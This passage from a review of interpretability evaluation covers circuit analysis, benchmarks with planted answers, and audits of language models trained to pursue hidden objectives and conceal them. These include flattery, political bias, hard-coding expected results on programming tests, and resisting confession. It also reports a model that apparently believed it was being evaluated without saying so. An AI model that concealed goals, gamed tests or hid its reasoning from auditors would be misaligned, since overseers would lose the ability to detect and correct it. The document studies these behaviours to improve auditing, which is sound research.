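One of their results suggests a partial solution. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. The complexity of the map may therefore provide information that the score does not, and a trained network should at least reach a perfect score with a simpler map than a random network needs.

### Living with more than one explanation

Richer interventions can help in cases like the two-unit example, but researchers have to know which ones to add. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that if some explanation fits perfectly, adding interventions can reduce the number of explanations that do but never increase it. In a large network, however, a backup may become active only on certain inputs, and finding it can require a search like the one that exposed the gaps in the indirect-object circuit.

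The decisive interventions also put the network into unusual states. A and B always agree in normal use, so forcing A to 1 while B is 0 creates a combination that no sentence produces. In the example, this reveals a real second path, but a patch can also activate a dormant path this way. Evidence from such states is more convincing if the path also carries a signal on ordinary inputs, as A and B both do.

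It is reasonable to prefer the simpler of two explanations when the more complicated one predicts nothing extra. But simplicity is a poor guide to redundant mechanisms, because a backup looks unnecessary until the main mechanism fails. Simplicity also leaves some ambiguity in practice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Méloux and colleagues' finding that many incompatible circuits are both faithful and minimal.

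The remaining option is to report every circuit that fits, or at least what those circuits have in common. For the two units, researchers would report that either path is sufficient and that the faithfulness test cannot determine which one the network uses. Knowing either path is enough to predict the output, but someone who wants to disable the behaviour has to know about both. For GPT-2, the full set of circuits could be too large to list or to learn much from. Hu and colleagues point to studies in which the general algorithm stayed fairly stable across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed, so the circuits that fit might carry out the same steps with different heads. The XOR networks show that researchers cannot assume the steps will be the same.

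Méloux and colleagues also discuss no longer requiring an explanation to be unique, and judging explanations by whether they help people predict or control a network. This position is consistent, but researchers who take it can no longer claim to have found *the* circuit for a task. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that such causal claims should be stated with the assumptions they rest on.

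### Language models as circuit explainers

Wang and colleagues designed many experiments by hand, and testing several rival explanations takes even more. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had language models do this work. Their agent receives a circuit that researchers have already located. For each component, it examines the activations, proposes a role, and writes code for an intervention that could refute the proposal. If the result contradicts the proposal, the agent tries again.

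On 84 small circuits with known roles, the best model for each measure chose the right category for 79% of components and correctly described 83% of the tasks. Detailed descriptions of what each component did were less accurate, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but more often went wrong when testing those hypotheses, through incomplete plans, code that failed to run or questions they left unresolved. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may well have fewer problems with the code, but a wrong hypothesis can still pass a test that runs without errors.

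Khan and colleagues left the indirect-object task out of their benchmark because the models might have memorized the published answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer from GPT-5 that illustrates the risk. GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and refers to the heads "reported for GPT-2-small" in earlier work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic. An agent that gives the accepted account of this circuit may have recalled it without testing anything. Khan and colleagues' study also included a less familiar circuit, which adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of its ten components, including some that had no effect on the answer because other components performed the same function.

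## Interpretability methods tested on models with known answers

Khan and colleagues could grade their agent's answers because they already knew what every component of the small circuits did. Nobody knows this for an ordinary network, so if a method finds nothing, it may have missed the mechanism or there may have been none to find. Researchers therefore build models in which they have planted part of the answer themselves, and measure how much of it a method recovers.

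### Networks that run a known program

Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers published in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without training. One program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A network can do this with an MLP that writes a 1 beside every "x" and a 0 beside every other letter, and an attention head that averages these marks over all positions up to the current one. A method for finding circuits should pick out that MLP and that head, and the correct description of the head is that it averages the marks, not that it looks for "x".

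Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones because the compiler gives each intermediate result its own place in the activations. A method might do well on them only for that reason. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, uses trained networks instead. The training makes the same swaps as a test of interchange-intervention accuracy and penalises the network when its answer differs from the program's. It also penalises the network if patching a component outside the intended circuit changes the answer. The circuit is then known, but the weights look more like those of an ordinary model.

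Such networks can also be used to check the tests themselves. The two compiled circuits passed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, so the GPT-2 circuits did not fail because the tests are impossible to pass. However, the XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues fitted several algorithms at once, so a network trained to match one program may also match another, and a method that finds the second program is not necessarily wrong.

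### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark that compares methods on a common set of four tasks and five models. One track is for locating circuits, and the other is for locating intermediate results, termed causal variables.

In the circuit track, each method produces circuits of several sizes, and its score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. Suppose one method's circuits keep 40%, 80% and 95% of a model's performance with 1%, 5% and 20% of its connections, while another's keep 10%, 60% and 97%. The second method looks better if a researcher reports only the largest circuits, but the first has the larger area. Scoring by area prevents researchers from reporting only the size at which their method does best. The best scores came from attribution methods, which estimate the importance of each component, and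 mask optimisation methods, which learn which components to keep. The score still measures faithfulness under a particular ablation, so it has the problems that Miller and colleagues found.

The variable track tests whether a method can find where a model stores information the task requires. When adding 14 and 25, for example, a model might record that the last digits produce no carry. If a researcher replaces this record with the one from 17 + 25, which does produce a carry, the answer should change from 39 to 49. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method that learns from examples of such swaps, did best. SAE features did no better than plain neurons. This counts against SAEs more than losing to a supervised method does, because neurons can be used without training a dictionary.

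*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries improved on these results. In the circuit track, the gains came from combining several methods and from dropping components whose contribution was unstable. In the variable track, the gains came from methods with non-linear maps. The variable-track gains need a control before they count as better localisation, because Sutter and colleagues reached perfect scores with flexible maps on networks with random weights.

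### Casper's argument and the planted triggers

A method that won both tracks might still not be useful. Stephen Casper, a researcher who has criticised the field's standards, argued in 2023 that a test can follow the scientific method and still show little about a method's usefulness. He cited his own earlier work, in which he and his colleagues had judged ways of grouping neurons entirely by proxy measures. He also objected to scoring a method by the quantity it was trained to optimise, unless that quantity is exactly what people care about.

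To avoid picking convenient targets, Casper examined all four papers from the 2021 NeurIPS conference with "interpretability" in their titles. In his view, none tied its evaluation to anything of practical value. The sample is tiny, but the larger counts by Nauta and by Suh and colleagues suggest the same. He proposed that tools should have to compete on one of three tasks: predicting how a model will handle new inputs, guiding changes to the model, or replacing it with a simpler one.

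Casper and colleagues tested interpretability tools by planting 12 triggers in an image network. Each trigger was a particular patch, style or object that made the network give a wrong answer the researchers had chosen. The triggers imitate faults that ordinary test images do not reveal. Saliency maps can help find a trigger only if someone already has an image that contains it. The researchers gave 16 saliency tools such images, and the tools still often failed to mark the trigger.

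Feature synthesis tools, which include feature visualisation, generate images from the network alone and could in principle expose a trigger nobody has seen. People looked at images from nine of these tools and tried to pick the trigger from a list of options. Three of the four feature visualisation methods did poorly. Even with the better tools, people chose correctly less than half the time on average. They did best when they saw the output of all nine tools together. In practice, an investigator would not have a list to choose from, so these results probably overstate how well the tools would work.

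Casper's demand for usefulness doesn't replace tests of faithfulness, because Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighter would pass many tests of usefulness without being faithful. A planted trigger guards against this better than most tasks do, because the person has to name the actual cause of the error. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since moved towards Casper's position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team says it shifted over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for safety.

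### Language models with hidden behaviours

A fault planted in a language model can be harder to describe than a patch in a picture. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that rewarded it during training. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it. This shows that an audit can succeed, but four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed, and a team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer.

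In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the game repeatable by using a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. In copies of Llama 3.3 70B, they planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They trained some copies on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on documents that describe it. To teach the models not to confess, they then trained some only on examples of good concealment (supervised fine-tuning) and others also on confessions as examples of what to avoid (KTO). Combining these gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

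The investigator could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end of each run it named ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times for every combination of model and tool. The table gives the overall success rates they report for individual tools.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
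|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the answer begins, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. None of the top three tools looks inside the model.

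Five tools did examine the models' internals: SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which reads off the next word predicted from a middle layer) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations). When models were taught concealment by fine-tuning alone, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents but made almost no difference for those trained on conversations. With KTO, they lowered the rate by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained ones. The gains and losses roughly cancel. Much of the harm came from honesty steering, which led models to admit to faults they did not have. The other four tools would average about three points above chat alone.

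Some cases differ greatly from the average. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in eight with SAEs, whose latents pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two of the tools that do not use the model's internals.

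Finding evidence was often not enough to identify a model's behaviour. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected results. The SAEs returned latents about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. The investigator also never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A more capable investigator might use the same tools more effectively.

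The comparison is also somewhat uneven. The investigator could give the helper model a hint about what to look for, whereas the SAEs, logit lens and activation oracles always ran on the same 50 generic prompts. A behaviour that appears only in conversations with Anthropic staff may be undetectable from those prompts. Allowing ten guesses also makes a lucky match more likely, particularly for common faults such as flattery. Scoring the guesses for one model against the behaviour planted in another would show how often guesses match by chance.

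Two later studies report more favourable results for methods that examine a model's internals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that investigators using its tool, described below, beat the baselines at auditing an intentionally misaligned model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

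### Whether planted answers are easier to find

All of these results depend on how closely a planted fault resembles one that a model acquires by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their planted faults may be easier to find. They cite Minder and colleagues, who showed that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A natural fault might be spread more widely.

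The results depended heavily on how the behaviours were planted. Averaged over tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. Testing a tool only on the easiest type would therefore have greatly overstated how well it works. On the hardest type, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

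Shone and Dunlap's method benefits more directly from planting the fault, because it compares each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original. Someone auditing a new model for a fault that arose in ordinary training has no otherwise identical model without the fault to compare it with.

Planting can also make a fault harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist confessing, which a naturally flawed model might not do. The SAEs they used were made for the original Llama model, so they might have no latent for a behaviour added later. The success rate on natural faults could therefore be higher or lower than the rate on planted ones. Results on planted faults are still good evidence of how tools rank on a given type of model, and a tool's failure on the easiest type is a reason to doubt it.

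### Tools that translate activations into text

Some tools return a description in plain language instead of latents or numbers. A second language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation from the model under study and generates the description. Because the verbaliser has knowledge of its own, its description may include information that was not in the activation. If the studied model processes a sentence about the United States and the verbaliser outputs that the currency is the dollar, the verbaliser may have decoded the currency from the activation, or it may have decoded the country and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

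Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared activation verbalisers with a baseline that got the original text and the question but no activations. On six sets of factual questions, LIT, a verbaliser trained to answer questions about activations, averaged 64% with Llama 3.1 8B, the same as the baseline. With Ministral 8B, LIT got 61% and the baseline 68%. Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model that hasn't been trained for the purpose, did much worse than the baseline with both models. Correct answers to such questions therefore can't show that a verbaliser reports anything beyond the input.

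A better question is one that only the studied model can answer. Li and colleagues trained a model on biographies of invented people. They then asked verbalisers, which had never seen the biographies, about the people's countries, food and hobbies. The table shows LIT's accuracy on two of these attributes.

| Biographies | Country | Favourite game |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes typical for the name | 72% | 42% |
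| The same attributes, shuffled among people | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people with invented attributes | 0% | 0% |

The high scores in the first row came from stereotypes about names. When the facts contradicted the stereotypes, LIT scored higher against the original, unshuffled answers than against what the studied model had learned. The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they look, because a verbaliser would have had to spell out made-up words it had never encountered. The shuffled row uses real words, so its results are hard to explain that way.

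Li and colleagues also reversed the test, giving the verbaliser biographies that the studied model had never seen. A faithful verbaliser should then score zero, but LIT scored between 12% and 45%. Some of its correct answers may have been guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but even guesses from the right list would have come from the verbaliser's training, not the activations.

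Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, add a check that the older tools lack. One network, the verbaliser, describes an activation in text, and a second, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original. A text containing only stereotypes would not let the reconstructor do this well. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations.

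Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show how a true statement can go unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, always with length 1. An explanation that correctly says "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But the average of right and left is zero, so the reconstructor has no better guess than before, and the expected squared error is 2 either way. In general, the lowest possible error for an explanation z is

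2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Information that leaves this average unchanged earns nothing.

Lek and colleagues also tested the explanations that four released NLAs write. Given only the explanation, a language model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. Yet over three quarters of the claims in the explanations were unsupported by the source text or contradicted by it. For example, where one source sentence gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the NLA wrote Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. When Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs themselves, confabulation and badly written text increased as reconstruction improved. Their alternative training method, Flow-NLA, kept much of the gain in information and limited the increase in confabulation.

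The judge compared the explanations with the text, so three quarters is not the rate of false claims about the model. The invented names are plain errors, but the claims about the model's reasoning that an auditor most wants, such as "the model suspects that this is a test", will often have no support in the text. The text cannot show whether such a claim is an error or a discovery.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, therefore designed tests closer to an audit. In one, Qwen3-8B had to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book or a writer's native language. It was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, for almost all of 32 ways of asking. Reading the text itself is the baseline that LIT failed to beat. But a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone,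 so the text contained the information. The NLA may simply have learned to state guesses that Qwen does not normally make. Training a copy of Qwen to describe texts in the same style, without activations, would test that.

Another of their tests concerns the model's behaviour rather than the text. The researchers gave Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the square to see whether the square had caused the error. A judge had to infer the cause from the NLA's description. Performance rose early in training and then stopped improving, and none of Bazzani and Mossing's improvements to the NLA raised it much.

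*Would this change your answer?* (2026) sets a more general version of this task. A language model reads a transcript and predicts whether a change to the prompt would alter the studied model's behaviour. It uses either the transcript alone or the transcript and up to five calls to a tool that reads activations. Bazzani and Mossing cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that several activation-based tools, including NLAs, did not improve such predictions over the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done if the prompt had been different.

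More training does not reliably improve the descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing found that after the first 100 rounds of training, descriptions became less likely to reveal how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims in a short final phase made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

Developers still have a growing need for such tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so a reader of their outputs can catch less. Anthropic already uses tools that turn activations into text as the basis for monitors in production, but the team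 does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The published tests are consistent with that caution. Investigators can treat an alarming description as a lead and check it by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when NLAs indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. An innocuous description is harder to use because an NLA can omit information in the activations and still earn a high reward.

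## What the cases share and the reporting standards proposed

In all nine cases, researchers learned most about an explanation by comparing it with something else, such as a random network, a simpler method, people who had not seen the explanation, or a rival explanation.

| Explanation | Claim | Control or test | Result | Standard it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | The map shows what the network learned | Networks with random weights | Some methods give the same map | Repeat the method on a random network |
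| Heat maps scored by deletion | The marked pixels matter most to the output | Edge detectors, other fill colours, known answers | Rankings of methods change with the test | Check the measure before using it |
| Explanations shown to people | They help people predict the model | People without the explanation | Clear gains on a few tasks, little or none on most | Test the intended use on people |
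| Class-selective neurons | Selective units matter most | Ablation, and training that penalises selectivity | Networks work well with much less selectivity | Intervene, and predict where the damage will occur |
| Feature visualisations | The image shows what a unit detects | Photographs that activate the unit | Photographs help people more | Beat the simplest alternative |
| Descriptions from top examples | The description fits the unit | Random directions, weaker activations, other datasets | Random directions show as many patterns | Test the whole range, including near misses |
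| SAE latents | Latents are the network's own concepts | Random networks, partly random SAEs, new seeds | Similar description scores in many settings, and many latents do not recur | Report stability as well as readability |
| Circuits | These components produce the behaviour | Ablation, random circuits, rival circuits | Good average scores, but gaps and several possible answers | Report every explanation that fits |
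| Tools tested on planted answers | The tool reveals a hidden behaviour | Ordinary chat with the model | Little average gain from examining internals | Compare with methods that use only outputs |

A failed control undermines the evidence for a claim, as happened with BERT's neurons when random directions also showed patterns. It is less damaging for a method to lose to a baseline, as synthetic images did to photographs, because the method may still be informative. Heat maps that don't help people may still be faithful to the model, and when several circuits reproduce a behaviour, each may describe something real.

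Researchers have more reason to run such checks on methods they already doubt, so these cases do not show how often explanations fail in general.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first published in December 2025 and revised in November 2026, separates four kinds of failure:

- **Estimation error.** The result would change with another sample or random seed, as the scores of single latents do.
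- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A one-sentence description of a neuron that responds to several unrelated things is an example.
- **Non-identifiability.** Incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with circuits for XOR.
- **Mismatch.** Researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another. The selectivity index describes a unit's responses, but the claim concerned its effects.

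More data reduces only the first of the four problems. A random network can expose many mismatches, but it cannot help in choosing between two circuits that both work.

### General advice and a scorecard

Leavitt and Morcos made four recommendations in 2020, which they present as a collection of good practices and not as a discovery:

- State and test a specific, falsifiable hypothesis, preferably a causal one, such as that changing one dimension of a representation will change a particular part of the output. The test should also show whether a result comes from the network or from the method.
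- Be more sceptical the more impressive a picture seems. Show examples beside a baseline, or show where they lie in the whole distribution.
- Quantify the method. Leavitt and Morcos point out that random weights and a rank correlation were enough for most of the 2018 conclusions about saliency maps.
- If a method should inform people, check that it does.

This advice addresses most of the problems in the table, but not the problem with circuits. Wang and colleagues did most of what it recommends, and their evidence still did not single out one circuit. The advice also does not specify how many random networks to use or how large a difference has to be.

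Lee and colleagues want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They give the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose between the masculine "el" and the feminine "la". Suppose that all doctors in its training data are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose "el" might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. Both explanations fit the training data, but they predict different responses to a female doctor or a male teacher, so researchers can distinguish between them by testing the model on sentences about such people.

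Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods. One family, concept bottleneck models, first predicts concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and then uses those concepts to reach an answer.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
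| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family clearly passes on all three counts. SAEs get a "no" partly because their latents depend on the training data. In one study that Lee and colleagues cite, a latent for refusing requests, found in chat data, failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, with no scoring rule that someone else could apply. They also assign falsifiability to methods, although it is a property of claims. An experiment could easily refute the claim that deleting the word with the largest attention weight will change the answer most, but not a text coloured by attention weight with no such prediction attached. Lee and colleagues seem to have this second use of attention in mind.

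### Declaring what an explanation has to answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, fitted to a limited number of observations. It asks researchers to declare three things before judging the fit:

- the questions that the explanation should answer, and how much weight each one has;
- the explanations they are willing to consider, such as circuits or linear probes;
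- the measure of error.

The error of an explanation e is then its average error over the questions q:

L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

where D measures how far apart two answers are.

Suppose each question is which name a language model will choose after a researcher swaps some activations between two sentences, and each wrong prediction counts as an error of 1. If a proposed algorithm is wrong on 12 of 100 swaps, its average error is 0.12. Interchange-intervention accuracy is one minus this error, or 88%. Probe accuracy and circuit faithfulness fit the same scheme, with other questions and measures of error. Ablation with zeros and ablation with averages count as different questions.

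Researchers can still choose questions that favour their explanation. The scheme only requires them to disclose the choice, so a reader can see, for instance, that they considered just three candidate algorithms.

Researchers should then report the remaining error of the best explanation among those they allowed. If the best linear probe is wrong 40% of the time, the network may not store the information linearly. They should also report uncertainty. With 12 errors in 100 randomly chosen swaps, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 6% to 20%, and repeating the analysis with other seeds, datasets and settings may widen the range. Finally, they should state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternative explanations it leaves open.

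When several explanations fit, the remedy depends on the reason. With probes and SAEs, the reason is often that many different models can fit the same data, and restricting researchers to simpler explanations can help. In circuit analysis, the network itself more often has several sufficient causes, as in the example with two parallel paths, and researchers then need further interventions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the formalism as a design tool and does not require the symbols to be written out in every paper, but it says authors should be able to state their questions, candidates and error measure if asked.

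### Testing against randomised networks

The paper shows the need for controls by reproducing the dead-fish error in a language model. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT network with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. It then took the main directions of variation in each layer and tested whether a sentence's position along each direction correlated with the review being positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, although the network had learned nothing. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment with nontrivial accuracy.

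Chance alone can produce these correlations. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real relation, so testing 1,000 irrelevant units at the 0.05 level should yield about 50 false discoveries. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a unit here needs a p-value below 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false discovery to at most 5%.

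The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth one with k × 0.05/1,000. Suppose the five smallest are 0.00001, 0.00004, 0.00012, 0.00018 and 0.0004. The thresholds are 0.00005, 0.0001, 0.00015, 0.0002 and 0.00025, so the first four pass. If no later p-value meets its threshold, the researcher reports four units instead of the two that pass under Bonferroni, but accepts that up to 5% of reported discoveries may be false on average. The authors deliberately applied no correction, and they do not expect their weak correlations to survive one.

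The probe's accuracy need not be luck, because random networks preserve information about the words in their input, as the experiments with SAEs suggested. The right comparison is therefore with random networks and not with random guessing. The proposed test applies the same method to B random networks and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1).

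With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and the trained network has to beat all 20 to reach it. If one random network matches the trained network, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

Twenty random networks are too few if someone tests 1,000 units separately with a Bonferroni correction, because reaching the corrected threshold of 0.00005 would take at least 19,999. An alternative that needs only 20 is to compare the highest unit score in the trained network with the highest in each random network. Every random network has the same 1,000 chances to produce a high score by chance, so a single test at the usual threshold is enough. However, the result supports a claim only about the best unit.

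The authors ran the test on three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks:

- **Sentiment.** Every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The later layers did show an upward trend.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers of BERT beat the random networks. Much of the information was already present in the vectors for single words.
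- **Places.** A probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, and after random layers this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did better by the end, with a gap of about 25 standard deviations.

The sentiment result does not prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, since a test can miss a real difference. The result for places shows why researchers should report the size of an effect as well as its p-value, because the scores of random networks vary so little that a modest improvement can amount to many standard deviations.

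A test like this need not take much compute. Some alternatives to full randomisation, such as randomly rotating one layer's activations or shuffling the labels, require no retraining and at most one run of the network. Each alternative tests something different. Keeping the trained word vectors while randomising the later layers, as in the experiment with places, tests what those layers add, whereas randomising everything tests the effect of training as a whole.

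Outperforming a random network is only a first step, as it was for saliency maps. The appendix claims that no dead-salmon result can remain after full randomisation, but a test at the 5% level still allows false positives up to 5% of the time.

### Assumptions behind causal claims

Lin and Liu propose that researchers state why an experiment supports a causal claim. They borrow the idea from econometrics, where researchers studying the effect of a training programme on wages, for example, have to state the conditions under which their comparison reveals that effect, called identification assumptions. For a circuit found by patching, these assumptions include that the circuit contains every causal path, that patching does not activate a dormant path, and that the chosen score captures the behaviour.

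Under the proposed standards, authors should say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions in a numbered section, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. Research on SAEs illustrates the benefit. Earlier papers relied on the unstated assumption that an SAE recovers the network's own set of features. A later study found that about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, which counts against that assumption.

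Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found that none had a section dedicated to identification assumptions, although six discussed some. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without explaining why the score would support it, and three did so in part. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers. None had a dedicated section, and between 19 and 26 substituted a score for an argument, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements between the coders.

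The second audit is weak evidence. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. A section from the main text would not appear there, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed. The coders also agreed poorly with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they reached 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted a score. The first audit searched the main texts, but it used one coder and a hand-picked sample, and Lin and Liu say it cannot show how common the problem is.

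Some of its ratings also seem harsh. Wang and colleagues' paper gets no credit for testing whether its claims could fail, even though they searched for sets of heads that would show the circuit to be incomplete and reported finding some. That search is more informative than a numbered assumption with no test. But Lin and Liu's case for disclosure doesn't depend on the counts, because a reader who doesn't know what a causal conclusion assumes can't tell what would overturn it.

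Hu and colleagues give a more detailed account of which evidence supports which conclusion. After a general warning that every result depends on how researchers measure it, they set out five principles:

1. Treat the choice of object, such as a neuron, a circuit or a pattern across many units, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does.
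4. Find out how the components depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across networks and conditions, and revisit the choice of object if necessary.

An experiment on mice illustrates the fourth principle. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Researchers needed both tests to show that either side can maintain the plan and that the connection between them lets one restore the other.

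The fifth principle is relevant when SAEs trained from different seeds find different latents. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which individual latents were unstable but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible, so a claim about a subspace may hold up even when a claim about one latent doesn't. The principles don't specify an acceptable error or number of controls, so they complement the statistical scheme but can't replace it.

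### Checking every step of a mechanism

A description of a network can give the right output on every test and still get the intermediate steps wrong. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only matching outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps to match too. They hold that a network's internal structure contains an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can try to extract.

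Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a way to test the steps. The researcher writes the explanation as a program with one step for each block of the network. One function translates activations into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. The proposal has four main axioms:

- **Component equivalence.** Given the symbols read from the network before a block, the matching step produces the symbols read after it.
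- **Prefix equivalence.** The program, run from the start up to any step, produces the same symbols as the network at that point.
- **Component replaceability.** Replacing one block with the matching step leaves the network's answer unchanged.
- **Prefix replaceability.** So does replacing everything up to that point.

Each condition may fail on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Researchers estimate ε from the failure rate on test inputs and report a confidence interval, as in the example with 12 errors in 100.

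Testing each step separately is not enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps fails on 2% of inputs, independently of the others, at least one step fails on about 18% of inputs (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known study of a network that performs modular addition provided evidence similar to what the two component axioms require, but not what the two prefix axioms require.

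They applied the axioms to that network and to a small transformer they had trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. The input is a list of conditions such as "a or b" and "not b or c", and the transformer has to determine whether any choice of true and false values satisfies them all. It was right on 99.76% of test cases. According to their analysis, its first layer parses the conditions and its second checks possible values. This is feasible because five variables have only 32 combinations of values.

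The axioms are demanding and require a program that covers the whole computation under study. Palumbo and colleagues call them necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and leave it to others to judge whether a program is understandable. The translation functions also need limits, because flexible maps have matched algorithms even to random language models.

### Choosing between explanations that fit

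Ayonrinde and Jaburi also ask which of two competing explanations researchers should prefer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) begins with two teams that studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms. To decide such cases, it collects "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. An explanation must be falsifiable and give a causal, step-by-step account. Simplicity, success on new data and being "hard to vary" matter most for choosing among explanations that meet both requirements.

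An explanation E is hard to vary if small changes to it do not improve the score

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E,

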